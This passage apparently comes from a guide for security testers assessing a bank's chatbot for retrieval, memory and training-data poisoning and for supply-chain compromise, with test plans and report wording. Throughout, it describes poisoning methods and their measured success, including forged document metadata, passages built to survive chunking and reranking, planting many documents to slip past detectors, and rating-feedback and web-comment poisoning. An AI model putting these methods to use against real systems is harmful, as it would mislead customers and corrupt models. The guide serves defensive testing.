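| Crawled pages | Edit a page or post a comment | The input, if the application searches the page; the weights, if a developer trains on it | After the next crawl or the next training run |

The bank's customers might be able to rate answers, upload evidence for a dispute and have the chatbot remember their preferences. The bank's own developers are more likely to be able to upload fine-tuning data, through a vendor's service. A tester with a developer's login could upload some examples, then check that models belonging to other accounts haven't changed.

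The third column matters most for testing. The chatbot's answer depends on three things:

answer = f(w, q, d),

where w is the weights, q is the customer's question, and d is the text that the application adds from documents or memory. Retrieval poisoning changes d, and training poisoning changes w. If the bank deletes a poisoned document, the application can no longer add it to the input. If the bank deletes a poisoned training example after training, the weights stay as they are.

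### A harmless marker

To test a route, the tester can submit a made-up fact and look for it elsewhere. The bank should provide a test environment for this, meaning a separate copy of the chatbot with no real customers, and should agree in advance to the planting of false text. The fact needs a name that appears nowhere else, such as "The bank's mascot is a heron called Odrin Pell". A test of the document route could go like this:

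1. From account B, ask "What is the bank's mascot called?" in 20 new conversations. The question shouldn't include the name, because the chatbot might simply repeat it.
2. From account A, upload a short document containing the fact, using the ordinary upload page.
3. Confirm that the system stored it, by checking the document list or asking the bank to search its index.
4. Ask the same question from account B in 20 more new conversations. Ask from account A too, since the application may show a document only to the person who uploaded it.
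5. Ask the same question on a copy of the system without the document, as a control. If there is no second copy, use the answers from step 1.
6. Delete the document as an ordinary user would, then check the index and ask again.

If the name appears in 14 of account B's 20 answers and in none of the control answers, the tester has shown that one customer can change what another customer reads. The name is so unusual that even one appearance would need an explanation.

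If the name appears in none of 20 answers after deletion, the true rate at which it appears could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Searching the index gives better evidence that the document is gone.

The heron marker doesn't contradict any genuine document, so it shows only that the route is open. To learn whether a false document can override a true one, the tester could upload a document with the wrong deadline for disputing a payment and leave the correct help document in place. The test environment is essential here because a real customer might act on the wrong deadline.

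The tester also has to clean up after the test, because the chatbot may have saved the heron in account B's memory and the bank may keep conversations for later training. With a list of every marker, the bank's developers could remove them.

### Testing storage and answers separately

If the heron never appears, the tester needs to know at which stage it was lost. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives a procedure for testing the stages of a retrieval system separately. The tester first sends a marked document through the real ingestion process, which turns an upload into searchable text. The tester then confirms that a search returns the document before checking whether the model uses it.

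| Stage | What to check | Can two customer logins show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Whether the application accepts the document | Usually |
| Indexing | Whether the text is in the search index | Only if the application lists what it has indexed |
| Retrieval | Whether a search returns the marked passage | Only if answers show their sources |
| Answer | Whether the chatbot repeats the fact | Yes |
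| Deletion | Whether the text has left the index and any cache | Only partly, through later answers |

A cache stores recent results for the application to reuse. If it holds an old search result, the chatbot may keep mentioning the heron after the bank has removed the document from the index.

To test the two middle stages, the tester usually needs the bank to provide access to the search system or its logs. With that access, the tester can also send searches directly, using different customers' credentials. OWASP AI Exchange counts a search as a failure if it returns a document the customer has no right to see, even if the model doesn't use it.

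Search results can reveal harm that the marker misses. Searching documents and adding them to the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures retrieval on its own and points out that a planted document can push genuine evidence out of the results before the model reads anything. The bank's chatbot could then give a poor answer about disputes without repeating a word of the planted text, so the tester should check that the correct help document is still among the results.

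OWASP AI Exchange also recommends forging a document's metadata, such as its source, author and date. The bank's tester could upload two documents that give the heron different names, one labelled as a customer upload and the other as a notice from the compliance department. If the chatbot answers with the name in the compliance notice, the tester swaps the names and repeats the test. If it again gives the name in the compliance notice, its answers depend on a label that any customer can write.

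The tester should use the access a real attacker would have. Adding a document through an administrator's account shows what an administrator could do, but not whether a customer's upload would get as far into the system.

### Measured attacks on retrieval

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured how much a planted passage changes a model's answers. They used PoisonedRAG, an attack that writes passages stating false answers to particular questions. They tested it on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a public question set. For each question, a search gave the answering model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five passages.

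| Planted passages per question | Answers containing the false target, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One | 60 |
| Five | 96 |

The 17 in the first row show why a test needs a control. Without one, a tester would have blamed the planted passage for some answers that would have contained the same words anyway.

Dahal and Xiong also removed the planted text and asked again. In the test with one passage, 46 answers contained the target only after they planted the passage, and the target disappeared from 45 of those when they removed it. This is strong evidence that the passage caused those answers, and a tester can make the same check without seeing the weights.

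An answer can mention a false claim without accepting it, for example "One document gives this date, but it looks unreliable". When another language model was used to classify the same 100 answers from the one-passage test, only 35 were classified as endorsing the false claim and nine as uncertain. The bank's tester should count mentions and endorsements separately. A mention is enough to show that the planted document reached the model, but a customer is more likely to be misled if the chatbot presents the claim as true.

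The number of planted documents can also affect whether a detector catches them. Two detectors in the study looked for unusual gaps or spread in the search scores, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean searches. Each caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the target when there was one planted passage per question, but neither caught any of the 96 when there were five, presumably because the planted passages filled the results and all had similar scores. A tester who uploads one heron document and sees an alarm should therefore upload several before concluding that the alarm works.

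A marker can also fail because the tester wrote it badly. Many applications split documents into short chunks before indexing them. They may also use a reranker, a second model that sorts the search results by how well each chunk answers the question. When Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps to a system using GPT-4o and the Natural Questions question set, in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 88.20% to 13.25%.

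Nie and colleagues then built an attack for this kind of system, and it succeeded 92.19% of the time. It uses passages that still make sense after the application cuts them up, because each part states the subject and the false answer. In the main version, the attacker tunes the passages against openly available models similar to the target's reranker. A tester who sees a long document fail should at least try a short paragraph that answers the question directly, because the failure may reflect where the application cut the text rather than any protection.

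### Measured attacks on memory

Memory needs a slightly different test, because many assistants keep separate memories for each user. Someone else's document could put a false note into a user's memory. To test for this, the tester gives the chatbot a document containing a marker, starts a new conversation from the same account and asks a question that the note would affect. The tester then repeats the question from a second account to check whether the memory has leaked to other customers.

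*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured three stages of such an attack on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false note, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. When the notes were about the user's preferences or beliefs and the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%.

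The later stages depended heavily on what the user asked next. These are the ranges across the six models for the same kind of note:

| Stage | Later question on a related topic | Later question on an unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|
| Memory system retrieves the note | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Note affects the answer, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |

A tester who plants a false preference about savings accounts and then asks about lost cards will probably see no effect. The whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for related questions when a separate program selected the memories, but in at most 1% for unrelated questions.

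The wording of the document mattered even more than the choice of model. The researchers used a language model to improve their instructions over repeated attempts. A simpler attack, hiding the false note in a made-up user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. A plain marker could fail in the same way, so a tester who sees it fail learns little about whether a determined attacker would succeed.

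Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases. These attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

Some systems share one memory among all their users. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an assistant that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. An ordinary user tried to plant a note that would make the assistant look up the wrong patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty and 6.67% of the time when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient.

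These figures are rough, since the experiment used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, and 6.67% of 50 isn't a whole number. But the size of the drop suggests that a new test environment can exaggerate the risk. The bank's tester should ask for realistic documents and memories in the test copy. The tester should also try a subject the system has little information about, because an attacker could choose one.

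Restricting what the assistant saves would reduce the risk but might make it less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that an assistant that readily saves and retrieves memories performs better on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. A chatbot that passed the tester's prompt-injection tests therefore still needs to be tested for memory poisoning.

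### Why the marker test is weak for training

If the tester submits the heron through ratings or corrections and doesn't see it again by the end of a two-week test, the bank may not have trained the model in that time. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) says only that providers update their models with user feedback "periodically", so the next update could be months away.

Users can influence which answers a model learns to prefer by rating its answers, without writing any themselves. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, a user asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then approves the answer when it is false. The researchers simulated this feedback and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000. The false statements were about invented things, such as an animal called a wag.

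Given a true and a false statement, the trained model chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before. But at this volume of poisoned data, the false claim didn't appear in answers to open questions such as "What is a wag?" Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it appeared in only 16% of open answers. A tester who asked only what the mascot was called could therefore miss a change that a multiple-choice question would reveal.

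Other behaviours were easier to plant. After training on 200 poisoned examples that favoured insecure code, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of open coding tasks. Commercial services may have safeguards that this experiment didn't include, but the result shows that a harmless made-up fact may be a poor substitute for the behaviour an attacker would choose.

Filters may also discard the marker before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in pretraining data. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages to avoid putting harmful text on the live web.

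| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of pages |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% of those |
| The page then passes the language, quality and other filters | 5.5% of those |
| All three | About 0.13% of pages |

On a page with comments, a marker has about a 4% chance of reaching the dataset (0.719 × 0.055). If a tester posted one on each of ten such pages, the chance that at least one reached the dataset would be only about one in three, assuming the outcomes were independent. An attacker with automated accounts could post on far more pages. At a success rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data.

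Pages with planted comments passed these filters almost as often as pages with their original comments, which passed 7.2% of the time. The filters check things like language and writing quality, so a well-written false claim can pass.

Even a marker that reaches the training data may have no visible effect. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed about 250 documents, but a careful tester might submit only one. Later training can also weaken the effect. When Graf and colleagues poisoned small models and then trained them to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the original effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

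A rough calculation shows how little a missing marker means. Suppose the training route is open, and give these chances to each step:

- 10% that the bank trains the model before the test ends;
- 50% that the marker passes the filters;
- 20% that one example has an effect the tester can see.

The chance of seeing the marker is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1%. A tester who was 50% sure that the route was open should still be 49.7% sure after seeing nothing. If a retrieval test that detects an open route 90% of the time found nothing, the tester's confidence would fall from 50% to about 9%. The inputs are invented, but the training test will be weak whenever any one of its steps is unlikely.

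If the heron marker does appear in an answer, the chatbot may have read it from a copy still in the retrieval corpus or a saved memory. The tester would have to remove any such copies and ask again before suspecting that the marker is in the weights.

### What a staging pipeline or a training log adds

The bank can avoid much of the waiting by giving the tester a staging pipeline, a separate copy of the process that collects, filters and prepares training data. The tester submits a marker through an ordinary account, the bank runs the copy, and both check the output for the marker. If it appears, an ordinary customer can get text into the training set. The bank could then train a test copy of the model to see whether the text changes its answers.

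With a log of accepted training examples, a tester can answer part of the same question on the live system. For each example, the log should record the account that submitted it, the time, the filters' decisions and the dataset version that includes it. A record of rejected examples would also let the tester tell whether a filter stopped the marker or the system never collected it.

With either of these, the tester can also measure how much one customer could contribute. If one account submits 20 different markers and all 20 enter the training set, the bank should ask what would stop that account from submitting 250. If only three enter, a per-account limit may be working, but an attacker might get around it by opening more accounts.

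Both methods cover only the training that the bank controls. If the bank sends conversations to a model vendor, the vendor would have to search its own logs. The filters may also treat a harmless mention of a heron differently from a wrong payment deadline, so the staging test should include false statements that resemble a real attack.

### A vendor's narrower definition

Some companies sell poisoning tests that cover only the routes open to users. Synack, which runs penetration tests through a network of outside researchers, lists training data poisoning and supply chain among the eight OWASP categories it tests. Its 2024 data sheet says poisoning is a risk "if an LLM learns from user feedback and input". The liodeus guide left out both categories, but the two sources disagree less than they seem to, because Synack's definition covers only the poisoning that a user can attempt.

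That definition leaves out poison in pretraining data, in datasets from other companies and in fine-tuning examples written by the operator's staff. It also leaves out a backdoor in the model before anyone could use the application. If the bank's chatbot doesn't learn from customers, this definition leaves nothing to test, even if the downloaded model already gives the wrong deadline for one shop.

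Synack's data sheet, *Pentesting AI and Large Language Models*, says that the company's researchers use OWASP's list as a guide. It doesn't explain how a tester would find out whether the model had trained on the false input. Without that information, a clean result could mean that no training took place. The data sheet is a short sales document, however, and Synack's testers may do more than it describes.

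Synack defines the supply-chain category almost as narrowly, as calls to vulnerable libraries or services, and gives an outdated Python library as its example. A tester can sometimes spot such a library from version clues. The definition doesn't mention model files, adapters or datasets.

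## What should a tester ask for, and what should the report say?

Testing for training data poisoning can mean very different work at different companies. SecureLayer7's *Training data poisoning* describes mapping the client's training data sources before probing for suspected triggers. Escape's automated scanner has a check named after each of the two risks, documented in *Injection* and *Security Test*. The listed settings for the supply-chain check are the type of interface to cover and whether to skip the check. Neither setting gives the scanner a model file or a list of components.

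A client therefore needs to know which steps the tester took. A tester who wants to take more steps has to ask for the evidence before the test starts.

### The steps in OWASP's testing guide

OWASP published its AI Testing Guide in November 2025 and still classes it as an incubator project, meaning one at an early stage. Three of the 32 tests in OWASP's files deal directly with the two risks: AITG-MOD-03 (poisoned training sets), AITG-INF-01 (supply-chain tampering) and AITG-INF-05 (fine-tuning poisoning).

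The steps below come from mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions for AI agents that paraphrases OWASP's guide, so the original wording may differ.

| Test | Step | Possible with schemas and logins? | What the full step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-03 | Audit the sources of the training data | No | Provenance records |
| MOD-03 | Try known triggers | Yes | Nothing more |
| MOD-03 | Try unusual cases and rare categories | Yes | Nothing more |
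| MOD-03 | Compare with a clean baseline | Partly | A reference model and matching settings |
| MOD-03 | Look for statistical anomalies in the training data | No | The data |
| INF-01 | Check model files against hashes and signatures | No | The files and the publisher's signature |
| INF-01 | Scan model files for malicious code | No | The files |
| INF-01 | Check packages for known vulnerabilities | Partly, from version clues | A component list |
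| INF-01 | Check that plugins and extensions are authentic | No | Their files and publishers |
| INF-01 | Look for unauthorised changes to the deployed model | No | Hashes from the live server, or attestation |
| INF-01 | Review the software bill of materials | No | The document itself |
| INF-05 | Audit how the operator checks fine-tuning data | No | Procedures and staff to interview |
| INF-05 | See whether the pipeline accepts malicious examples | Partly, if users can submit data | A staging pipeline |
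| INF-05 | Test access controls on the pipeline | Partly, by checking that customers can't get in | Staff accounts with different permissions |
| INF-05 | Check the model's integrity after fine-tuning | No | Files and hashes |
| INF-05 | Compare the fine-tuned model with benchmarks | Partly | The expected results, and ideally the base model |

The bank's tester can complete two of the 16 steps, start five and do nothing about the other nine. Completing either of the two depends on guessing the right input.

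The paraphrase also shows how a tester can run these tests without learning much. mastepanoski allows 15 to 20 minutes for the model tests, or less than three minutes each if the agent runs all seven. An agent could try a short list of known triggers in that time, but it couldn't investigate where a training set came from. For chatbots, the instructions prioritize the application tests and three infrastructure tests, including INF-01. MOD-03 is not among them, although a table in the same document gives it the highest priority.

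Some of this work may be someone else's responsibility. OWASP AI Exchange treats the search for permanent changes caused by poisoning as part of model performance validation, which means checking that the model still meets its acceptance criteria, and describes AI security testing as a separate activity. The bank's developers could assume that the outside tester is looking for poisoning, while the tester assumes that the developers already looked for it. The tester should ask who validates the model and request the latest results.

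The bank has an advantage because it knows its own rules. It could ask the chatbot for the dispute deadline for purchases at each of the 500 shops its customers use most, and a program could check the answers. This would catch the planted wrong deadline from the earlier example if the shop were on the list and the question were close enough to the trigger. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but someone has to think of deadlines as a possible target first.

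### What to request before the test

A tester can use government guidance to write the first draft of a request. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* names six things that vendors may get from others: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The tester can ask the bank who supplied each one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to find out which AI vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it. The answer would show whether customers' conversations with the chatbot could end up in a vendor's next training set.

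Records that show how components are connected are more useful than a list of their names. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) calls for provenance tracking of data sources and model origins. *Compromised 3rd party models or code*, a page of draft controls for the HITRUST security certification, includes a link between the dataset, the model and the pipeline configuration. With that link, a tester who finds a suspicious support conversation can work out which version of the chatbot trained on it. OWASP also recommends reproducible pipelines, which let a developer repeat training and compare the results.

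The bank's tester could ask for these items, roughly in order of how easy they are to provide:

1. The names and versions of the model, adapter, gateway and outside services, and the date of the last change to each.
2. An AI bill of materials with hashes, and the build logs for the running version.
3. A test environment, with access to the search index and a direct connection to the model.
4. The fine-tuning data, with a record of who could edit it.
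5. The weights and adapter, or supervised access to them.
6. Provenance records for the base model's pretraining data.

The bank should have most of the first four items if its own staff built the chatbot. Only the vendor of a closed model can provide the last two.

### What a contract can add

A customer has the most influence over a vendor before signing. The bank could ask for terms that require the vendor to:

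- provide an updated component list with each release;
- tell the bank before changing the model, and promptly after discovering a compromise;
- keep build and training logs for an agreed period;
- state whether it trains on the bank's conversations;
- let a named outside tester see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement.

The last term is easy to forget. If the contract lets the vendor disclose a document only to the bank's employees, the bank may be unable to show its tester evidence it already has. The bank also needs permission to test the vendor's service, since a login doesn't by itself authorise an attack on the vendor's servers.

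A large vendor may refuse and offer its standard documents instead. The bank can then choose another vendor or accept the gap, and the test report should record the refusal.

Banks in the European Union also have help from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. For technology services that support a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, or a third party it appoints, rights of access, inspection and audit. A chatbot that explains fees may not count as such a service. Even if it does, the supplier may not have kept useful records of its training data.

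### What the EU AI Act makes available

The EU AI Act requires several documents about training, intended for different readers. The AI Office, listed in the table, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots.

| Document or data | Who can get it under the Act | What the bank's tester could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of a general-purpose model's training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Anyone | The main sources, but not individual documents |
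| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model, Article 53(1)(a) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing, unless the vendor shares it voluntarily |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Those companies | The type and origin of the data and how the vendor prepared it, if the bank may pass this on |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system, Article 11 | National authorities | Nothing, unless the provider shares it voluntarily |
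| Training data of a high-risk system, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities, where they need it for their work | Nothing |

The public summary is the only one a tester can read without anyone's help. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A small expired domain bought by an attacker could easily fall outside that 10%. The summary also contains no hashes or copies of the documents, so a tester can use it to decide what to ask the vendor but not to check for poison.

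The third document is more promising for a bank that builds its own chatbot on a vendor's model. But the Act lets the vendor protect trade secrets, and if the bank buys a finished chatbot, the information may go to the chatbot's maker instead. The Act also exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence from the duties to prepare the second and third documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A bank using an exempt model may get less paperwork, although it can examine the weights itself.

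The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026.

The EU AI Act explicitly addresses poisoning in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. A system that decides whether someone is creditworthy is high-risk, but a chatbot that only answers questions about lost cards normally isn't. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

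Disclosure to a regulator doesn't directly help the bank's tester. Authorities must keep what they receive confidential, and the Act gives customers no right to ask them for a vendor's file. The vendor also only has to provide the model's technical documentation on request, so officials may never have read it, even if it is complete. If a vendor answers the tester's questions with "we comply with the AI Act", it has only made a legal claim, and the tester should still mark the training data as unexamined.

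### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 1% of systems like the bank's contain a compromise, and a test catches 10% of compromises and never raises a false alarm. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are compromised. The test catches ten of them and passes the other 90, along with 9,900 sound systems. The chance that a system with a clean result is compromised is therefore

90 / (90 + 9,900) ≈ 0.90%.

The tester's estimate has barely changed from the initial 1%. If the test instead catches 90% of compromises, only ten compromised systems pass, and the chance that a passing system is compromised falls to 10 / (10 + 9,900) ≈ 0.10%.

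In general, if p is the probability before the test, c is the share of compromises the test catches and f is the share of sound systems it wrongly flags, then

probability after a clean result = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

When p is small and there are no false alarms, this is close to p(1 − c). A test that catches 10% of compromises therefore lowers the risk by about a tenth, whether p is 1% or 0.1%.

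The experiment by Egler and colleagues on poisoned fine-tuning jobs provides some measured values for c. The table applies them to the same 1% starting point.

| Test | Catches | False alarms | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weak test | 10% | 0% | 0.90% |
| Invented strong test | 90% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Agent queries the model | 6.9% | 5% | 0.98% |
| Agent reads the training data | 43.1% | 5% | 0.60% |
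| Agent uses all tools | 60.1% | 5% | 0.42% |

These figures are only illustrative for the bank, and the 1% is a guess. Egler and colleagues chose eight attacks, and a real attacker might choose something easier or harder to find. Nobody has a random sample of real compromises to test against, because no collection includes the ones that everybody missed. A catch rate also depends on the tester's time and access, and attackers can change their methods after reading about a detector.

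The catch rate, c, also depends on the kind of compromise. Conversations with the chatbot would catch almost none of the malicious packages that steal keys without changing its answers. For those packages, c is close to zero, so a clean result barely changes the probability that one is present.

Combining tests helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose a system has a 1% probability of being compromised, and it passes two tests that each catch half of all compromises. The probability falls to about 0.25% if the tests' misses are independent, but only to about 0.50% if the second test misses everything the first missed. Trying two lists of trigger phrases is probably closer to the second case, while trying trigger phrases and checking file hashes is closer to the first.

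A tester can get a rough catch rate by asking the bank to plant some compromises. OWASP AI Exchange includes substituted models and tampered tools among its scenarios for AI agents, and the bank could borrow the idea. A separate team would mix ten backdoored adapters with harmless ones in a test copy. If the tester finds three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That range is wide and applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, but it is better than no figure. The exercise would also show whether the bank's own monitoring detects a replaced adapter.

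### A test plan for the bank

The plan's second column lists what the bank has already provided or any customer can see. If the tester doesn't receive the evidence in the third column, they can't use the conclusion in the last column and should mark the item as partly tested or untested.

| Question | Evidence available | Evidence requested | Test | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one customer's document change another's answers? | Two logins | Test environment; access to the search index | Upload a marker, ask from the other account, delete it and ask again | The route was open, or the marker didn't get through, in this copy on these dates |
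| Can customers' text enter the training set? | Rating buttons; privacy notice | Staging pipeline or log of accepted examples | Submit 20 markers and search the output | How many markers got in; nothing about past poisoning |
| Did someone poison the fine-tuning data? | None | The data and its edit history | Search for repeated rare phrases; compare stated deadlines with the bank's rules | These methods did or didn't find poison in the data supplied |
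| Does the model have a backdoor? | Chat access | Weights and adapter, or supervised access | Scan the weights; try any suspicious phrases in the chat; ask about 500 shops | These methods did or didn't find a backdoor |
| Is the vendor serving the model it names? | The name, if the documentation gives it | Direct connection; reference model | Compare answers to the same prompts | The answers are or aren't consistent with that model |
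| Are the deployed files the ones the publisher released? | None | Hashes from the live server; signed manifest | Check the signature and compare the hashes | The files match or differ; a match doesn't show that the release was safe |
| Is a known malicious package installed? | Version clues | Component list; build logs | Compare with public advisories | The list does or doesn't include a version reported by that date |

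The tester should agree on the plan with the bank before starting, since some requests may take weeks. OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting minimum coverage in advance, including how deeply to test each layer and how much material to use. If the bank agrees on 500 shops, the tester can't quietly reduce the number to 50 when time runs short.

### Wording for the test report

A report needs more detail than a single pass or fail. The report template in mastepanoski's instructions offers "pass", "fail", "partial" and "N/A" for each test, but no separate option for a test that nobody ran. A tester might write "N/A" because the bank withheld the files, and the bank's managers might read it as "this risk doesn't apply to us".

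The tester can use "tested", "partly tested" and "not tested" instead, and give the evidence in a few sentences. The details in these examples are invented. The first covers a route that the tester was able to test properly:

> From October 12 to 16, 2026, the tester examined customer uploads to the help documents in the test environment. The tester used account A to upload a document containing a marked name. The name appeared in 14 of account B's next 20 answers, compared with none of 20 before the upload. One customer can therefore change what another reads. The tester did not examine whether anyone has used this route on the live system.

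The report should give the rate of 14 in 20 because a model's answers vary. OWASP AI Exchange calls for observed rates and the steps to reproduce a result.

For a backdoor search without the weights, the wording has to be more limited:

> **The test partly covered planted behaviour in the model.** The tester asked three times for the dispute deadline at each of 500 shops and tried 40 published trigger phrases. All the deadlines were correct, and the phrases had no visible effect. The tester did not have the weights, the adapter or the fine-tuning data. The model could still contain a backdoor, and the tester cannot estimate what share of backdoors this test would catch.

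An untested item needs a reason and a next step:

> **The tester did not test whether the gateway or its packages had been compromised.** On October 5, the bank asked its hosting vendor for a component list and file hashes, and the vendor declined. The tester has no evidence for or against a compromise. The bank's vendor manager should request these records again before the contract renewal in January.

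Phrases such as "no supply-chain issues identified" are risky because they are literally true even if the tester never looked. None of these tests can support the claim that "the model is free of backdoors."

### Leaving these risks out of a short test

A tester with five days has good reasons to leave out the search for backdoors. If the search catches only a few per cent of compromises, a clean result hardly changes anyone's estimate of the risk. A day spent on prompt injection or access between accounts could instead find a flaw that the bank can fix that week. A weak test can even do harm if it adds a reassuring line to the report. These reasons support liodeus's advice to treat the two risks as less applicable.

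The report can later mislead readers who weren't involved in the test. An executive who sees eight tested categories and no serious findings may conclude that the chatbot is safe, without noticing that OWASP's list has ten categories. The bank might then approve the chatbot for more sensitive work based on a test that didn't examine the training data.

OWASP AI Exchange tells testers of AI agents to name the threat categories they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". For systems that search documents, it says an untested route into the corpus is "a finding, not an assumption of safety". The same reasoning applies to both training data and model files, though neither passage is specifically about them.

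The tester can name the missing evidence and who has it, and mark the item "unknown" instead of giving it a severity score. Otherwise, every report would contain the same paragraph about poisoning, which clients would learn to skip, and a client could reasonably complain about a serious-looking finding that reflects only the tester's short schedule. The report should also make clear whether the bank or the vendor refused access, or everyone agreed to leave the item out.

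In a five-day test, the best plan is probably to skip the broad backdoor search, test the upload route, and request the component list and file hashes on the first day. If the records arrive, comparing them with public advisories and a signed manifest may take only a few hours. If they don't, a note about the missing records belongs in the executive summary next to the main findings, because many readers will never open the appendix on scope.
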